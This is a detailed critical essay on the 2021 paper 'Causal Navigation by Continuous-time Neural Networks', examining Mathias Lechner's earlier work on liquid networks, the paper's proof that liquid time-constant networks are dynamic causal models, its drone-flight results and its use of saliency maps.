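# Mathias Lechner and causal navigation by continuous-time neural networks

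## The paper and the work behind it, up to 2020

Liquid networks are small recurrent neural networks that carry an internal state from one moment to the next, with a differential equation governing how that state changes. In December 2021 Charles Vorbach, Ramin Hasani, Alexander Amini, Mathias Lechner and Daniela Rus presented *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They had trained several kinds of network to fly a simulated drone from camera images, for instance towards a red cube. They claim that liquid networks learn the causal structure of such a task from the images and that other recurrent networks do not. If so, liquid networks should be more robust, because a controller that responds to the cube should keep working when the weather worsens, while one that responds to the trees behind the cube may not.

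Lechner is the fourth of the five authors and the only one from outside MIT. He was then at IST Austria, a research institute near Vienna. He did more of the groundwork than the author order suggests. He was first author of *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the neural circuit policy (NCP), the liquid model that the 2021 paper tests. Lechner and two co-authors had already reported in *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) that small circuits of biologically modelled neurons could match deep networks at control. Hasani wrote his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), on the same line of work, and in its acknowledgements he credits Lechner with "thousands of hours of research collaborations".

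### Imitation learning and how it goes wrong

All these controllers learn by imitation. Researchers record what an expert observes and does while performing a task, then train the network to reproduce each action from the matching observation. They can test the network in open loop, by feeding it recorded images and measuring how far its actions differ from the expert's, or in closed loop, by letting it steer so that its actions determine its next observations.

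A good open-loop score does not guarantee that a network will drive well. If an imitating network steers slightly too far to the left on recorded data, its score barely changes, because the next image comes from the expert's drive regardless. On the road, the next image shows the lane from a little off centre. A careful expert rarely produced that view, so the network has had little practice with it, and its next error is likely to be larger. Small errors compound in this way. A difference between the conditions of training and those of use is called distribution shift, and here the network's own driving causes it.

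Causal confusion is a more specific problem, in which the network relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's action. The usual example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network trains on images that include the dashboard, and a second trains on the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error. On the road, the second network drives well, while the first brakes only if the brake light is already on. The light is an effect of braking, but the two occur together so reliably in the recordings that the light is an excellent predictor of braking.

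De Haan and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose. They took standard control tasks, including the Atari game Pong, and added the expert's previous action to the network's input (in Pong, as a small number in a corner of the screen). The Pong network then predicted unseen expert moves better but played worse. They also reprint results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared networks with and without access to the car's past positions. The network with access had the lower error on recorded data, 0.834 against 0.989, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though with a wide spread.

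This matters for liquid networks because recurrent networks carry history by design. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the problem that an imitator that sees past observations can work out the previous action and rely on it. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the symptoms as low open-loop loss and poor closed-loop performance. Compounding errors alone produce the same symptoms, so a network that scores well on recordings and then crashes may or may not have confused causes with correlates.

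De Haan and colleagues use more than recordings to identify which variables drive the expert, because causes generally cannot be worked out from observation alone without further assumptions. They train one network to cover every guess about those variables, then choose between the guesses by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the candidates act and seeing how well they do. Vorbach and colleagues make the stronger claim that a liquid network can learn the causes from recorded demonstrations because of the form of its equation.

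### What "cause" means here

The 2021 paper takes its notion of cause from structural causal models. Such a model has one equation for each variable:

X_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i)

Here PA_i stands for the "parents" of X_i, its direct causes among the other variables, and U_i stands for noise, meaning everything else that affects X_i. Arrows drawn from each parent to its children must not form a loop.

Take a drone and a red cube, and suppose that whoever laid out the training flights liked to put the cube beside a sunlit clearing. Let G be the site chosen for a flight, C the position of the cube, S the position of the clearing and A the expert's steering:

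G = U_G
C = f_C(G, U_C)
S = f_S(G, U_S)
A = f_A(C, U_A)

The expert steers by the cube, so in the causal graph the cube (C) is the only parent of the steering (A). But the site determines both the cube and the clearing, so in the recordings the clearing predicts the steering almost as well as the cube does. A network that flew towards the sunlit clearing would get a good open-loop score.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the system, made to see its effect. In the model, it replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If C is set to a new value, for example by moving the cube to the far side of the wood, the expert's steering changes. If S is set to a new value, for example by shifting the clearing in a simulator, the steering stays the same. The same interventions would distinguish two kinds of imitator that can look nearly identical on the recordings alone.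 A network that has learned the cause changes its steering when the cube moves but not when the clearing does, while a confused network does the opposite.

### The liquid time-constant equation

The liquid time-constant network (LTC) is easiest to understand as the third in a series of equations, and Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, build it up that way. Hasani and Lechner share first authorship of that paper. The starting point is the neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), in which a neural network f directly gives the rate of change of the state x under an input I:

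dx/dt = f(x, I)

Nothing here guarantees that x ever settles down. The continuous-time recurrent network, which dates from 1993, adds a leak:

dx/dt = −x/τ + f(x, I)

When f is zero, the state decays to about 37% of its starting value over one time constant, τ. Each neuron has its own τ, which does not depend on the input.

The LTC changes the driving term. In place of f(x, I) it has f(x, I)(A − x), where A is a learned constant, so that f now sets how strongly the neuron moves towards the level A. Collecting the terms in x gives

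dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)]x + f(x, I)A

The term in brackets is the rate at which the neuron settles. Its inverse, τ/(1 + τf), is the effective time constant, which is called "liquid" because it changes with the input through f.

A single neuron illustrates this, with τ = 1, A = 1 and f = tanh(I), simplified to depend only on the input I. At I = 0, f is 0, the time constant is 1 and the neuron rests at 0. At I = 1, f is about 0.76, so the time constant falls to 1/1.76 ≈ 0.57 and the resting value rises to 0.76/1.76 ≈ 0.43. When the input switches from 0 to 1, the neuron covers 83% of the distance to its new resting value in one unit of time, but when the input switches back, it covers only 63% of the distance down in the same time. A continuous-time recurrent neuron with the same τ and f would also move to a new resting value (0.76), but at the same rate in both directions.

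Hasani and colleagues prove that the time constant and the state of an LTC neuron stay within fixed bounds. The proof assumes that f is a sigmoid, which is never negative. With tanh and a negative input, the guarantee no longer holds. At I = −1, for instance, the example neuron has a time constant of about 4.2, well above τ.

They give two reasons for choosing this form. The first is that the equation follows a standard description of neurons in small animals, where the current through a synapse depends on the receiving cell's voltage. The second is its likeness to dynamic causal models, which are used in brain imaging to describe how inputs drive a set of brain regions and alter the links between them. In both cases the input multiplies the state as well as adding to it. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* says only that the equation "might resemble" such a model. The abstract of Hasani's thesis,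 from April 2020, makes the stronger claim that LTCs "form a dynamic causal model". Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper is the attempt to prove this claim.

How expressive the equation is depends on how expressiveness is measured. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018) had shown that LTCs can in principle approximate a very broad class of systems. Hasani and colleagues found that LTCs traced longer, more intricate paths than neural ODEs when fed the same input, and concluded that LTCs were more expressive. A recent survey, *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), ranks them above continuous-time recurrent networks and below fully general neural ODEs. The survey's ranking seems right in the ordinary sense of "expressive", because the right-hand side of the LTC equation is one particular function of x and I, and a general neural ODE could take the same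 form. The LTC is therefore a restricted neural ODE, and if it helps a drone find a cube, that is because the restriction happens to suit the task.

### The neural circuit policy on the road

An NCP arranges LTC neurons in four layers (sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons), loosely modeled on the nervous system of the nematode worm *C. elegans*. The wiring rules in Hasani's thesis leave out most of the possible connections. Each sensory neuron connects to a set number of randomly chosen interneurons, and each connection is randomly made excitatory or inhibitory. Interneurons connect to command neurons in the same way. Any neuron left without an input receives the average number of connections. Command neurons also connect to one another, and each motor neuron receives input from a few of them.

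Lechner, Hasani and their colleagues tested this controller on lane keeping, in which a network steers a car from camera images. Convolutional layers reduce each image to 32 numbers. According to *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, 19 neurons and 253 synapses then turn these into a steering command. This control part has 1,065 trainable parameters, compared with 24,897 for a 64-neuron LSTM (long short-term memory, a widely used recurrent network). But the convolutional layers have another 79,420 parameters and are the same for every recurrent model in the comparison. With them included, the NCP system is about 23% smaller than the LSTM system. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) advertised a reduction in size of two orders of magnitude, but that holds only against networks with millions of parameters, such as the study's purely convolutional network, which has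 about five million.

The journal article draws on Hasani's thesis, which describes the tests in detail. For the open-loop test, the team recorded about five hours of driving around Boston, cut it into ten parts, and repeatedly trained on nine parts and tested on the remaining one.

| Model | Squared error on unseen recordings (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 neurons | 3.17 ± 3.85 |
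| NCP | 3.22 ± 3.92 |
| Continuous-time recurrent network, 64 neurons | 3.43 ± 4.55 |
| Convolutional network | 4.28 ± 4.63 |
| NCP, fully connected | 5.18 ± 4.19 |
| NCP, randomly wired | 5.19 ± 5.43 |

With spreads that wide, the models at the top of the table are tied. In the last two rows, changing the NCP's wiring raised its average error by more than half and its average training error about fivefold. The spread is large there too, but the four-layer wiring seems to have accounted for a good part of the NCP's performance. The causal argument of 2021 rests on the neuron's equation and does not address wiring.

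For the closed-loop test, the team trained the networks on 94 minutes of human driving on a private track, then let them steer a Toyota Prius around it at 4.47 metres per second (about 16 km/h). Each network drove five laps with a clean camera image and two laps at each of three levels of random pixel noise. The team counted a crash each time the car left the road and a person had to steer it back. Hasani reports that the NCP stayed on the road markedly better than the other networks as the noise grew. On recordings from the same track, it had ranked third of four, with a validation error of 5.09 against 3.70 for the LSTM. These open-loop scores did not predict how well the networks drove, a result de Haan and colleagues would have expected.

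Two laps per noise level is weak evidence, and adding pixel noise is an odd way to test for causes. The noise affects the road and the roadside alike, so the test cannot distinguish a network that steers by the road from one that steers by something that runs alongside it.

For that question the team used saliency maps, images that mark which parts of the input a network appears to respond to. The NCP's maps highlighted the area around the road's horizon. The LSTM's mostly marked the roadsides and shifted with the lighting, those of the continuous-time recurrent network were inconsistent, and the convolutional network's marked the roadsides but not the road itself. In his thesis, Hasani presents this under the heading "Comparing learned causal structures" and concludes that only the NCP had learned the desirable causal structure. The contrast is slightly less clear in IST Austria's announcement,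 where he describes the NCP as focusing on "the curbside and the horizon", since the curbside is close to what the LSTM's maps marked.

The word "causal" was already used for these pictures in 2020. MIT CSAIL's *These neural networks know what they're doing*, which announced the 2021 paper, presents the new research as building on the lane-keeping result. Vorbach and colleagues replaced the road with a red cube, which is much easier to find on a saliency map than a horizon, and added a mathematical argument for why a liquid network should respond to the cube.

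## The 2021 argument that liquid networks are causal models

The argument starts from a fact about differential equations in general. Suppose dx/dt = g(x), and g is Lipschitz, which means that its slope never exceeds some fixed limit. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem then guarantees exactly one solution from each starting point, at least for a while. The equation dx/dt = 2√x shows what can happen without that condition. The slope of √x is infinite at zero, and a state that starts at zero can either stay there for ever or grow as t². Where the theorem applies, a very small step forward in time has only one possible result:

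x(t + δt) = x(t) + δt · g(x(t))

The present state fixes the near future, and Vorbach and colleagues conclude that such a system forms a causal structure.

This step comes from *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019), which uses it to explain how a physicist infers causes from an equation that models a physical system. If a pendulum's position appears in the equation for its velocity, then position influences velocity. Four months before the drone preprint, *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) restated the argument more carefully. Entries of x(t) that "cause" the future of others in the 2019 text now "mathematically determine" it. A new footnote adds that the equations must describe the real physical mechanisms. Equations that only track a system's behaviour, for instance because something unobserved drives several of its variables,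 may have no causal meaning.

That footnote is a problem for the drone argument. An LTC's equation correctly describes the LTC but not the wood, the cube or the expert, so nobody can infer their causal structure from it.

### Neural ODEs and outside interventions

Vorbach and colleagues next rule out the plain neural ODE, which they write as dx/dt = f(x, t, θ), where θ stands for the network's weights. The equation has no input term, so once started, the state follows a single path whatever happens outside. If someone moved the cube in mid-flight, x would still follow the same path. Vorbach and colleagues conclude that a neural ODE cannot account for external interventions, meaning changes in the environment. This is correct for the equation as written.

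The problem with this argument is that the missing input was a choice of notation. In *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, which shares four authors with the 2021 paper, Hasani and colleagues had included an input I(t) in their equations for both the neural ODE and the ordinary continuous-time recurrent network. The 2021 paper omits the input from both but keeps it in the LTC.

A network needs an input to fly from camera images. The recurrent baselines flown in 2021 were an LSTM, an ODE-RNN (which runs a neural ODE between images and updates the state when a new image arrives) and a CT-GRU (a continuous-time version of another common recurrent network). All of them received camera features from convolutional layers of the same design as the NCP's, so the objection to input-free neural ODEs does not apply to them.

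An intervention does not need an input term either. Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, apply the interventions of structural causal models to differential equations by holding a variable at a fixed value while the rest of the system keeps evolving. Vorbach and colleagues cite this work in the passage where they say that neural ODEs cannot answer counterfactual questions. Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues (2016), in *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models*, extend the method to interventions that change over time. *Beyond Predictions in Neural ODEs* (2021) applies these ideas to neural ODEs and reports that, with suitable regularisation (a penalty on needless complexity), these models can recover a system's causal structure and predict the effects of interventions.

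*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Intervention Modeling* (Gwak, Sim and colleagues, 2020) lends some support to the 2021 argument. Gwak, Sim and colleagues found neural ODEs poorly suited to events such as giving a patient a drug, because the models do not treat observations and interventions separately. They therefore used a separate function for each. An LTC does not separate them either, since everything the camera picks up enters through the same input I, whether or not anyone has intervened.

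### Dynamic causal models

The positive half of the argument relies on the LTC's likeness to a dynamic causal model:

dx/dt = (A + IB)x + CI

Friston, Harrison and Penny introduced this method for brain imaging in *Dynamic causal modelling* (2003). Each entry of x is the activity of one brain region, and I is what the experimenters do to the person in the scanner. A holds the strengths of the links between regions when there is no input. C gives the direct effect of each input on each region, and B gives the effect of each input on the links.

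Imagine a volunteer who watches moving dots (input I₁) and who at certain times has instructions to attend to them (input I₂). A model with an early visual region x₁ and a motion region x₂ could be

dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + cI₁
dx₂/dt = (a₂₁ + bI₂)x₁ + a₂₂x₂

Here a₂₁, an entry of A, is the ordinary strength of the link from x₁ to x₂. The dots drive the early region through c, an entry of C. Attention changes the link by b, an entry of B. Attention might instead act on the motion region directly, in which case I₂ would need an entry in C rather than B. Researchers can fit both models to the scans and see which does better. *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* covers how to score such comparisons, and notes that B is usually of most interest.

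Much of what makes these models "causal" is not in the equation. The researchers decide beforehand which regions the variables represent, and they set the inputs themselves, so the inputs are interventions. In the drone recordings, by contrast, I is whatever the camera recorded during the expert's flight.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

Proposition 1 states that an LTC with a Lipschitz f can account for internal interventions (coefficient B) and external interventions (coefficient C) through its weights, and therefore forms a dynamic causal model. To prove it, Vorbach and colleagues set out to show that the LTC has a unique solution and that B and C exist.

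For uniqueness, the 2021 proof cites a lemma from the appendix of *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, which Hasani and colleagues prove for an LTC that has no input and whose f is never negative. The 2021 proof drops the condition on f and uses tanh, which can be negative. This gap is easy to close because, with tanh and a continuous input, the right-hand side is still smooth and grows at most in proportion to x. By a standard theorem, this guarantees a unique solution at all later times.

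The coefficients come from differentiating the LTC equation. It is easiest to follow for one neuron with input weight w, recurrent weight w_r and bias b, so that f = tanh(w_r x + wI + b) and

dx/dt = −x/τ + f · (A − x)

In this equation and the formulas below, A is the LTC's learned level, which has nothing to do with the matrix A of the brain model. Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to I gives w(1 − f²)(A − x). Setting x = 0 gives the external coefficient:

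C = w(1 − f²)A

Differentiating w(1 − f²)(A − x) once more, this time with respect to x, gives the internal one:

B = −w(1 − f²)[2w_r f(A − x) + 1]

C measures how strongly a change in input drives a neuron whose state is zero. B measures how the input alters the neuron's response to its own state. Vorbach and colleagues end the proof by observing that changing the weights changes both.

The calculus is right, but the proof shows only that an LTC is a smooth system with an input. The bilinear equation is by definition an approximation to a general system dx/dt = F(x, I), and any smooth F has these derivatives. A lesser problem is that in brain imaging, B and C are constants that researchers estimate from data, whereas here both vary with the input, and B also varies with the state.

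### The same test on an ordinary recurrent network

If the proposition is to explain why liquid networks learn causes and others do not, the others ought to fail its conditions. The ordinary continuous-time recurrent network is the obvious one to try:

dx/dt = −x/τ + tanh(w_r x + wI + b)

It has a unique solution. Hasani and colleagues quote that result in the lemma just before the one the 2021 proof cites. Its coefficients are C = w(1 − f²) and B = −2w w_r f(1 − f²).

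The two networks can be compared numerically using a single neuron with w = w_r = 1, b = 0, x = 0 and I = 1, and with A = 1 in the LTC. Then f = tanh(1) ≈ 0.762 and 1 − f² ≈ 0.420.

| Network | C | B |
|---|---|---|
| LTC | 0.42 | −0.420 × (2 × 0.762 + 1) ≈ −1.06 |
| Ordinary continuous-time recurrent network | 0.42 | −2 × 0.762 × 0.420 ≈ −0.64 |

Both networks meet the conditions, so by the reasoning of Proposition 1 both are dynamic causal models.

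The gap of 0.42 between the two values of B reflects a real difference. In an LTC the input directly changes how fast the neuron settles, which contributes the "+1" in the formula. In the ordinary network B comes entirely from the curvature of tanh. At zero input, with b and x also zero, tanh has no curvature, so the ordinary network's B is zero while the LTC's is −1. A defender of the LTC could cite this, because a dynamic causal model is an expansion around zero input. But a bias of 0.5 is enough to bring the ordinary network's B to −0.73, and training can set such a bias. The LTC has a more direct way for inputs to change its internal links, but this is not the difference in kind that the proposition requires.

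The ordinary network from the 2020 driving study would also have been a good control in the 2021 flights, but it was not included.

Vorbach and colleagues say there is no comparable proof for LSTMs, because LSTMs have no direct relation to dynamic causal models, but they concede that an LSTM's gates could count as an implicit intervention on its state. This is a significant concession, because at each step an LSTM multiplies its old memory by a "forget gate", a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The input thus changes how much the old state affects the new one, which is the effect B represents in a dynamic causal model. An LSTM moves in discrete steps, so the match with a differential equation is inexact, but its current state and input uniquely determine its next state. The lack of a proof that LSTMs are causal models is not evidence that they aren't, yet elsewhere in the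 paper Vorbach and colleagues state without qualification that LSTMs "are not causal models".

### The claim about training

Proposition 1 concerns the network's equation. The claim about learning comes afterwards, under the heading "Training LTCs via Gradient Descent Yields Causal Models". To train an LTC, one runs it forward from t₀ to t_n, measures the loss L at the end, and works out how each weight contributed to it. One way is the adjoint method, which tracks a(t) = ∂L/∂x(t), the sensitivity of the loss to the state at time t. Writing F for the right-hand side of the LTC equation, this quantity obeys

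da/dt = −aᵀ ∂F/∂x

Solving the equation backwards from t_n gives the value of a at every moment, and the gradient for the weights is the integral of aᵀ ∂F/∂θ over the flight. Vorbach and colleagues point out that a unique solution lets a solver retrace the forward path from its end point, and they describe the LTC's backward pass as causal too.

These formulas are standard for neural ODEs, including the ones that the paper excludes. They show that gradient descent can train an LTC. Even the retracing is less reliable in practice than in theory. Hasani and colleagues had warned of numerical errors when the adjoint method runs in reverse, and chose to store the forward states instead.

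Vorbach and colleagues make the causal claim in one sentence, writing that the interventions "facilitate the learning of the causal mapping" at each training iteration. They do not prove it. A proof would have to state assumptions about the recordings, such as which features of the scene vary independently, and show that under those assumptions the network with the lowest loss uses the right features. Proposition 1 does neither, and it applies equally to an untrained LTC with random weights.

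The proposition also applies to an LTC that has learned to steer by the wrong feature. If the cube and the sunlit clearing lie side by side in every recording, weights that steer by the cube give the same loss as weights that steer by the clearing. Both sets of weights have non-zero B and C, so the proposition does not favour the set that steers by the cube.

### What changed between preprint and publication

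Vorbach and colleagues posted their preprint in June 2021 and revised it that August. Its passage on neural ODEs begins, "Neural ODEs are not causal models". In the conference version, the researchers write only that neural ODEs "cannot account for external interventions". They acknowledge there that neural ODEs form "temporal causation", and attribute this failure to a lack of input-dependent terms.

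The equations also changed. In the preprint, the LTC equation has no input term, although the proof already has one inside the tanh, so the LTC as written has the same defect as the neural ODE. The published version adds the input I(t) to the LTC equation but not to those for the neural ODE and the ordinary recurrent network. The argument now relies on this contrast, which is partly a result of the revision.

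The revision also removed the preprint's phrase "by capturing the true causation of the tasks during learning", which had described how LTC-based models complete the tasks, and no longer called the result about gradient training "a core finding". But it kept the heading on gradient training and a sentence in the experiments section saying that NCPs can learn the true causation of a task. The revision narrowed the claim about neural ODEs much more than the claim about liquid networks.

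### Two meanings of "causal"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from using "causal" for two properties. In their introduction, Vorbach and colleagues call the mapping from pixels to navigation causal if one can intervene at each step and observe how the pixels determine the decision. This is a property of the network, whose state responds lawfully to its input. Every network they flew has it, since one can always alter an image and watch the output change.

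The other property is having learned what causes what in the world, and the promise of robustness depends on it. The paper infers this property from the first one within two sentences, but the inference does not follow. It restates that NCPs are dynamic causal models and then concludes, "Therefore, they can learn the true causation of a given task."

Brain researchers can connect the two because the variables in their models stand for named brain regions. A link in the model is therefore a claim about a link in the brain, which they can test against rival models. An LTC's neurons don't stand for named things in the scene, so even complete knowledge of B and C would not show whether the network steers by the cube or the clearing.

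"Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks" gives its best reply in its introduction, with the more modest claim that the LTC's properties can act as an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some solutions over others. Many settings of the weights may fit the recordings about equally well, and the form of the equation affects which of them training finds. The idea is reasonable, and Schölkopf notes that assumptions about the form of the function relating two variables can help to reveal which of them is the cause. But those assumptions are about the process that produced the data. The expert in the drone simulations was a path-planning program, and there is no obvious reason why an LTC's equation should resemble that program's steering rule.

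A bias can help even without a theorem behind it, possibly for reasons unrelated to causes. For example, a neuron with a variable time constant could hold a heading while a tree hides the cube and react quickly when the cube reappears. The claim that the bias helps is therefore empirical, and the evidence for it has to come from the flights.

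## The 2021 drone simulations and the saliency maps

Vorbach and colleagues flew their networks in AirSim, Microsoft's drone simulator, in a redwood forest and a residential neighbourhood. The expert was a program that mapped the space around the drone in one-metre blocks using simulated lidar (laser range-finding), searched the free blocks for a path to the target, smoothed the path into a curve and steered along it. The networks instead received camera images, recorded 20 times a second, and learned to output the direction the expert's drone moved next.

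The simulations had three tasks. In the static target task, the team put a red cube on a random free block less than 25 metres away and in view of the camera. In the chasing task, the cube moved along a random smooth path of 20 to 30 metres, staying a little ahead of the drone. In the hiking task, the drone had to reach a series of markers, at least 10 metres apart, on the surfaces of obstacles.

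The NCP, LSTM, ODE-RNN and CT-GRU each had 32 recurrent neurons behind identical convolutional layers with 16,168 parameters. For comparison, Vorbach and colleagues also tested a purely convolutional network (CNN), which has no memory. According to the preprint's appendix, they used training sequences of 64 images, or 3.2 seconds of flight. Most sequences from a hike therefore probably showed the approach to a single marker.

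The cube's random placement matters for the causal claim. No patch of scenery regularly accompanied the cube, unlike in the example of the sunlit clearing, so a network that steered by scenery alone should have scored badly on the recordings.

The drone's own motion was a more likely source of causal confusion. The expert followed a smooth curve and changed direction very little in a twentieth of a second, so a recurrent network could score well by repeating the previous move. The middle of the picture was another possible source, because the drone turned during recording to keep its camera facing the cube. Vorbach and colleagues do not say whether it also did this in the test flights. If it did, the simulator was aiming the camera at the target for every network.

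### Success in clear weather

The team flew each network 50 times in each condition. They do not say how close the drone had to come to the target for a flight to count as a success. These are the results for clear weather:

| Model | Static target | Chasing | Hiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 48% | 78% | 30% |
| CT-GRU | 40% | 38% | 0% |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% | 2% |
| ODE-RNN | 18% | 52% | 4% |
| CNN | 36% | 50% | 0% |

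With 50 flights each, luck alone can produce sizeable gaps. If two networks both had a true success rate of 50%, the difference between their observed rates would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.10, so a gap of up to about 20 percentage points would be unremarkable. On the static target, the NCP succeeded 24 times and the CT-GRU 20 times, a gap of 8 percentage points. By Fisher's exact test, the probability that two equally good networks would differ by at least this much is more than half. For chasing, where the NCP succeeded 39 times and the LSTM 33 times, the probability is about a quarter.

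Other gaps are hard to attribute to chance, including the NCP's lead over the LSTM and the ODE-RNN on the static target, and its lead over every network except the LSTM in chasing. The NCP clearly beat every rival only in hiking, where it succeeded 15 times and the next best network twice. A gap that large would occur in about one in a thousand comparisons of equally good networks.

The combined results make a stronger case for the NCP. The team also tested the static target and the chase in fog, light rain and heavy rain, and the static target when it was blocked from view, for ten conditions in all. The NCP had the highest success rate in eight of them and succeeded in 265 of its 500 flights. The CT-GRU came second, with 166 successes. Luck in individual flights cannot explain a gap that large.

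Luck in training might explain the differences in the flight results. The caption to the results in Vorbach and colleagues states that "agents and policies are reinitialized randomly" before each trial. This probably means that the team reset the drone's position and the network's internal state, though read literally it could mean that they trained 50 separate networks of each kind. The open-loop scores are averages of five results, apparently from five training runs, so the 50 flights for each design could be ten by each of five networks or all 50 by one. If one network made all 50, the table compares only a single trained example of each of the five designs.

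That would be a serious weakness, because training runs varied a lot. On the forest hiking recordings, the LSTM averaged −0.273, where −1 is perfect, with a standard deviation of 0.388. Vorbach and colleagues said in the conference's checklist that they had reported error bars, but the flight results have none.

### Fog and rain

The team trained the networks only on clear-weather recordings, so bad weather tested them under distribution shift.

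| Model | Static, fog | Static, heavy rain | Chasing, fog | Chasing, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 40% | 60% | 52% | 54% |
| CT-GRU | 8% | 32% | 36% | 42% |
| LSTM | 22% | 4% | 62% | 44% |
| ODE-RNN | 10% | 2% | 42% | 44% |
| CNN | 6% | 2% | 42% | 28% |

The NCP's most impressive result here is on the static target in heavy rain, where it succeeded 30 times, against 16 for the CT-GRU and one or two for each of the others. Most of its advantage disappears in the chasing task. The LSTM did better than the NCP in fog, and in heavy rain the NCP led the LSTM and the ODE-RNN by only 27 to 22, though both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

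Several of these numbers do not match the paper's text. Vorbach and colleagues write that all models did worse in heavy rain, but the NCP's success rate on the static target rose from 48% in clear weather to 60% in heavy rain, and the CT-GRU's success rate at chasing rose from 38% to 42%. Either increase could be due to chance. Vorbach and colleagues also write that heavy rain and fog left the LSTM and the ODE-RNN unable to complete the task, but each completed the chase in heavy rain 44% of the time.

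The results for a hidden target are also inconsistent. The CNN's success rate is 14% in the text and 4% in the table. Vorbach and colleagues describe it as at least 50% lower than the recurrent networks' rates, which is true of 4% but not of 14%, since the LSTM's rate was 20%. They also write that NCPs could handle the runs with the most occlusion while other models failed. The table shows no clear difference with a hidden target: the NCP succeeded 16 times, and the other recurrent networks succeeded 14, 12 and 10 times.

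Rain, like the pixel noise in the 2020 driving test, shows little about which parts of the image a network relies on. Fog is a little more informative, since it generally hides distant scenery more than a cube less than 25 metres away. On the static target, fog cut the CT-GRU's success from 40% to 8% but the NCP's only from 48% to 40%, which would make sense if the CT-GRU relied on the background. In chasing, however, fog lowered the CT-GRU's success by only two percentage points and the NCP's by 26.

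### Open-loop scores and flights

The network with the best open-loop score was often not the one that performed best in flight. The loss is the negative cosine of the angle between the network's direction and the expert's. On the forest hiking recordings, the ODE-RNN scored −0.896, equivalent to a constant error of about 26 degrees, and the NCP scored −0.676, or about 47 degrees. In flight, however, the ODE-RNN completed two hikes and the NCP completed 15.

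The chasing results show the same mismatch. In the forest, the NCP flew best of the four recurrent networks despite having the worst score (−0.936). In the neighbourhood, the CT-GRU had the best score (−0.979) but flew worst. The networks ranked in the same order by score and by flight performance only for the static target in the forest.

Either causal confusion or compounding errors could explain why the ODE-RNN scored well but flew badly. Vorbach and colleagues attributed the NCP's success in the hiking task to its "causal structure", but the flights alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so they turned to saliency maps.

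### How VisualBackProp makes a map

The maps come from a method that Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, developed for debugging networks that steer cars. It works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, one per filter, showing how strongly that filter responds at each place. Average each stack into a single grid.
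2. Take the averaged grid of the deepest layer and enlarge it to the size of the grid before it, spreading each value evenly over the area it came from.
3. Multiply the two grids together, place by place.
4. Repeat with each earlier layer until the map is as large as the image, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the network has two layers. The cube's location has a value of 0.9 in the early layer's grid and 0.8 in the deep layer's, while a patch of bright leaves has values of 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying each pair gives 0.72 for the cube and 0.09 for the leaves, so the leaves almost vanish from the map, although the early layer responded to both equally.

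The saliency-map calculation ends at the last convolutional layer. Bojarski and colleagues support it with a theorem about how much each pixel contributes to that layer, but the theorem does not cover the steering command. Their own car networks had three more layers after the last convolutional layer, which are not used to compute the map. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) raises the objection that these later layers also affect the output.

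In the drone networks, the whole recurrent controller comes after the last convolutional layer, so the saliency calculation does not include the LTC equation, its variable time constants or the NCP's wiring. The map shows what visual information reaches the controller, but not which parts of it the controller acts on.

The maps are still some evidence of what the NCP uses, though weaker evidence of what its rivals use. The team trained the convolutional layers together with each controller, so training with an NCP may have tuned those layers to the cube. If the layers pass on almost nothing else, the NCP has little else to steer by. But an LSTM may give no weight to the sunlit leaves that its map highlights. Even for the NCP, the maps are imperfect evidence, because a feature that looks faint on the map can have a large weight in the controller.

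### What the maps showed

Vorbach and colleagues report that when the target was static, the NCP's saliency maps highlighted the cube, and the other networks' maps did not show this pattern. The LSTM's maps were sensitive to lighting. When the drone chased a moving cube, the NCP's maps followed the cube, the CT-GRU's did not pick it out, and the LSTM's again varied with the light. The researchers write that the ODE-RNN stayed close to the target but occasionally lost it, which describes its flying more than its maps.

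The team prints example frames but no measurements of the saliency maps. Bojarski and colleagues had noted that no standard measure for such maps existed, but a simple one was possible here because the simulator has the cube's exact position. The team could have calculated how much of each map fell on the cube, in every frame and for every network. Without that, readers cannot tell how typical the examples are.

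The CT-GRU's results are also a reason to doubt that the maps show which network has learned the cause. It reached the static cube in 20 flights out of 50, compared with 24 for the NCP. Because the team had placed the cube at random, a network that ignored it could hardly have reached it that often, unless the simulator kept turning the camera towards it. So either the CT-GRU used the cube and its maps failed to show this, or the task did not require a network to find the cube for itself.

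The expert also steered around obstacles, so a tree trunk in the way caused its actions as directly as the cube did. A network that had learned the full causal structure would respond to both, so a saliency map that highlights some trees is not in itself evidence of causal confusion.

### From a marked cube to a cause

In their introduction, Vorbach and colleagues observe from the saliency maps that the NCP attends to the target throughout the flight. They conclude directly from this that its "learned attention profile on the input images" causes its next move. This assumes that the maps show what drives the network's behaviour, an assumption other researchers have tested for other kinds of saliency map.

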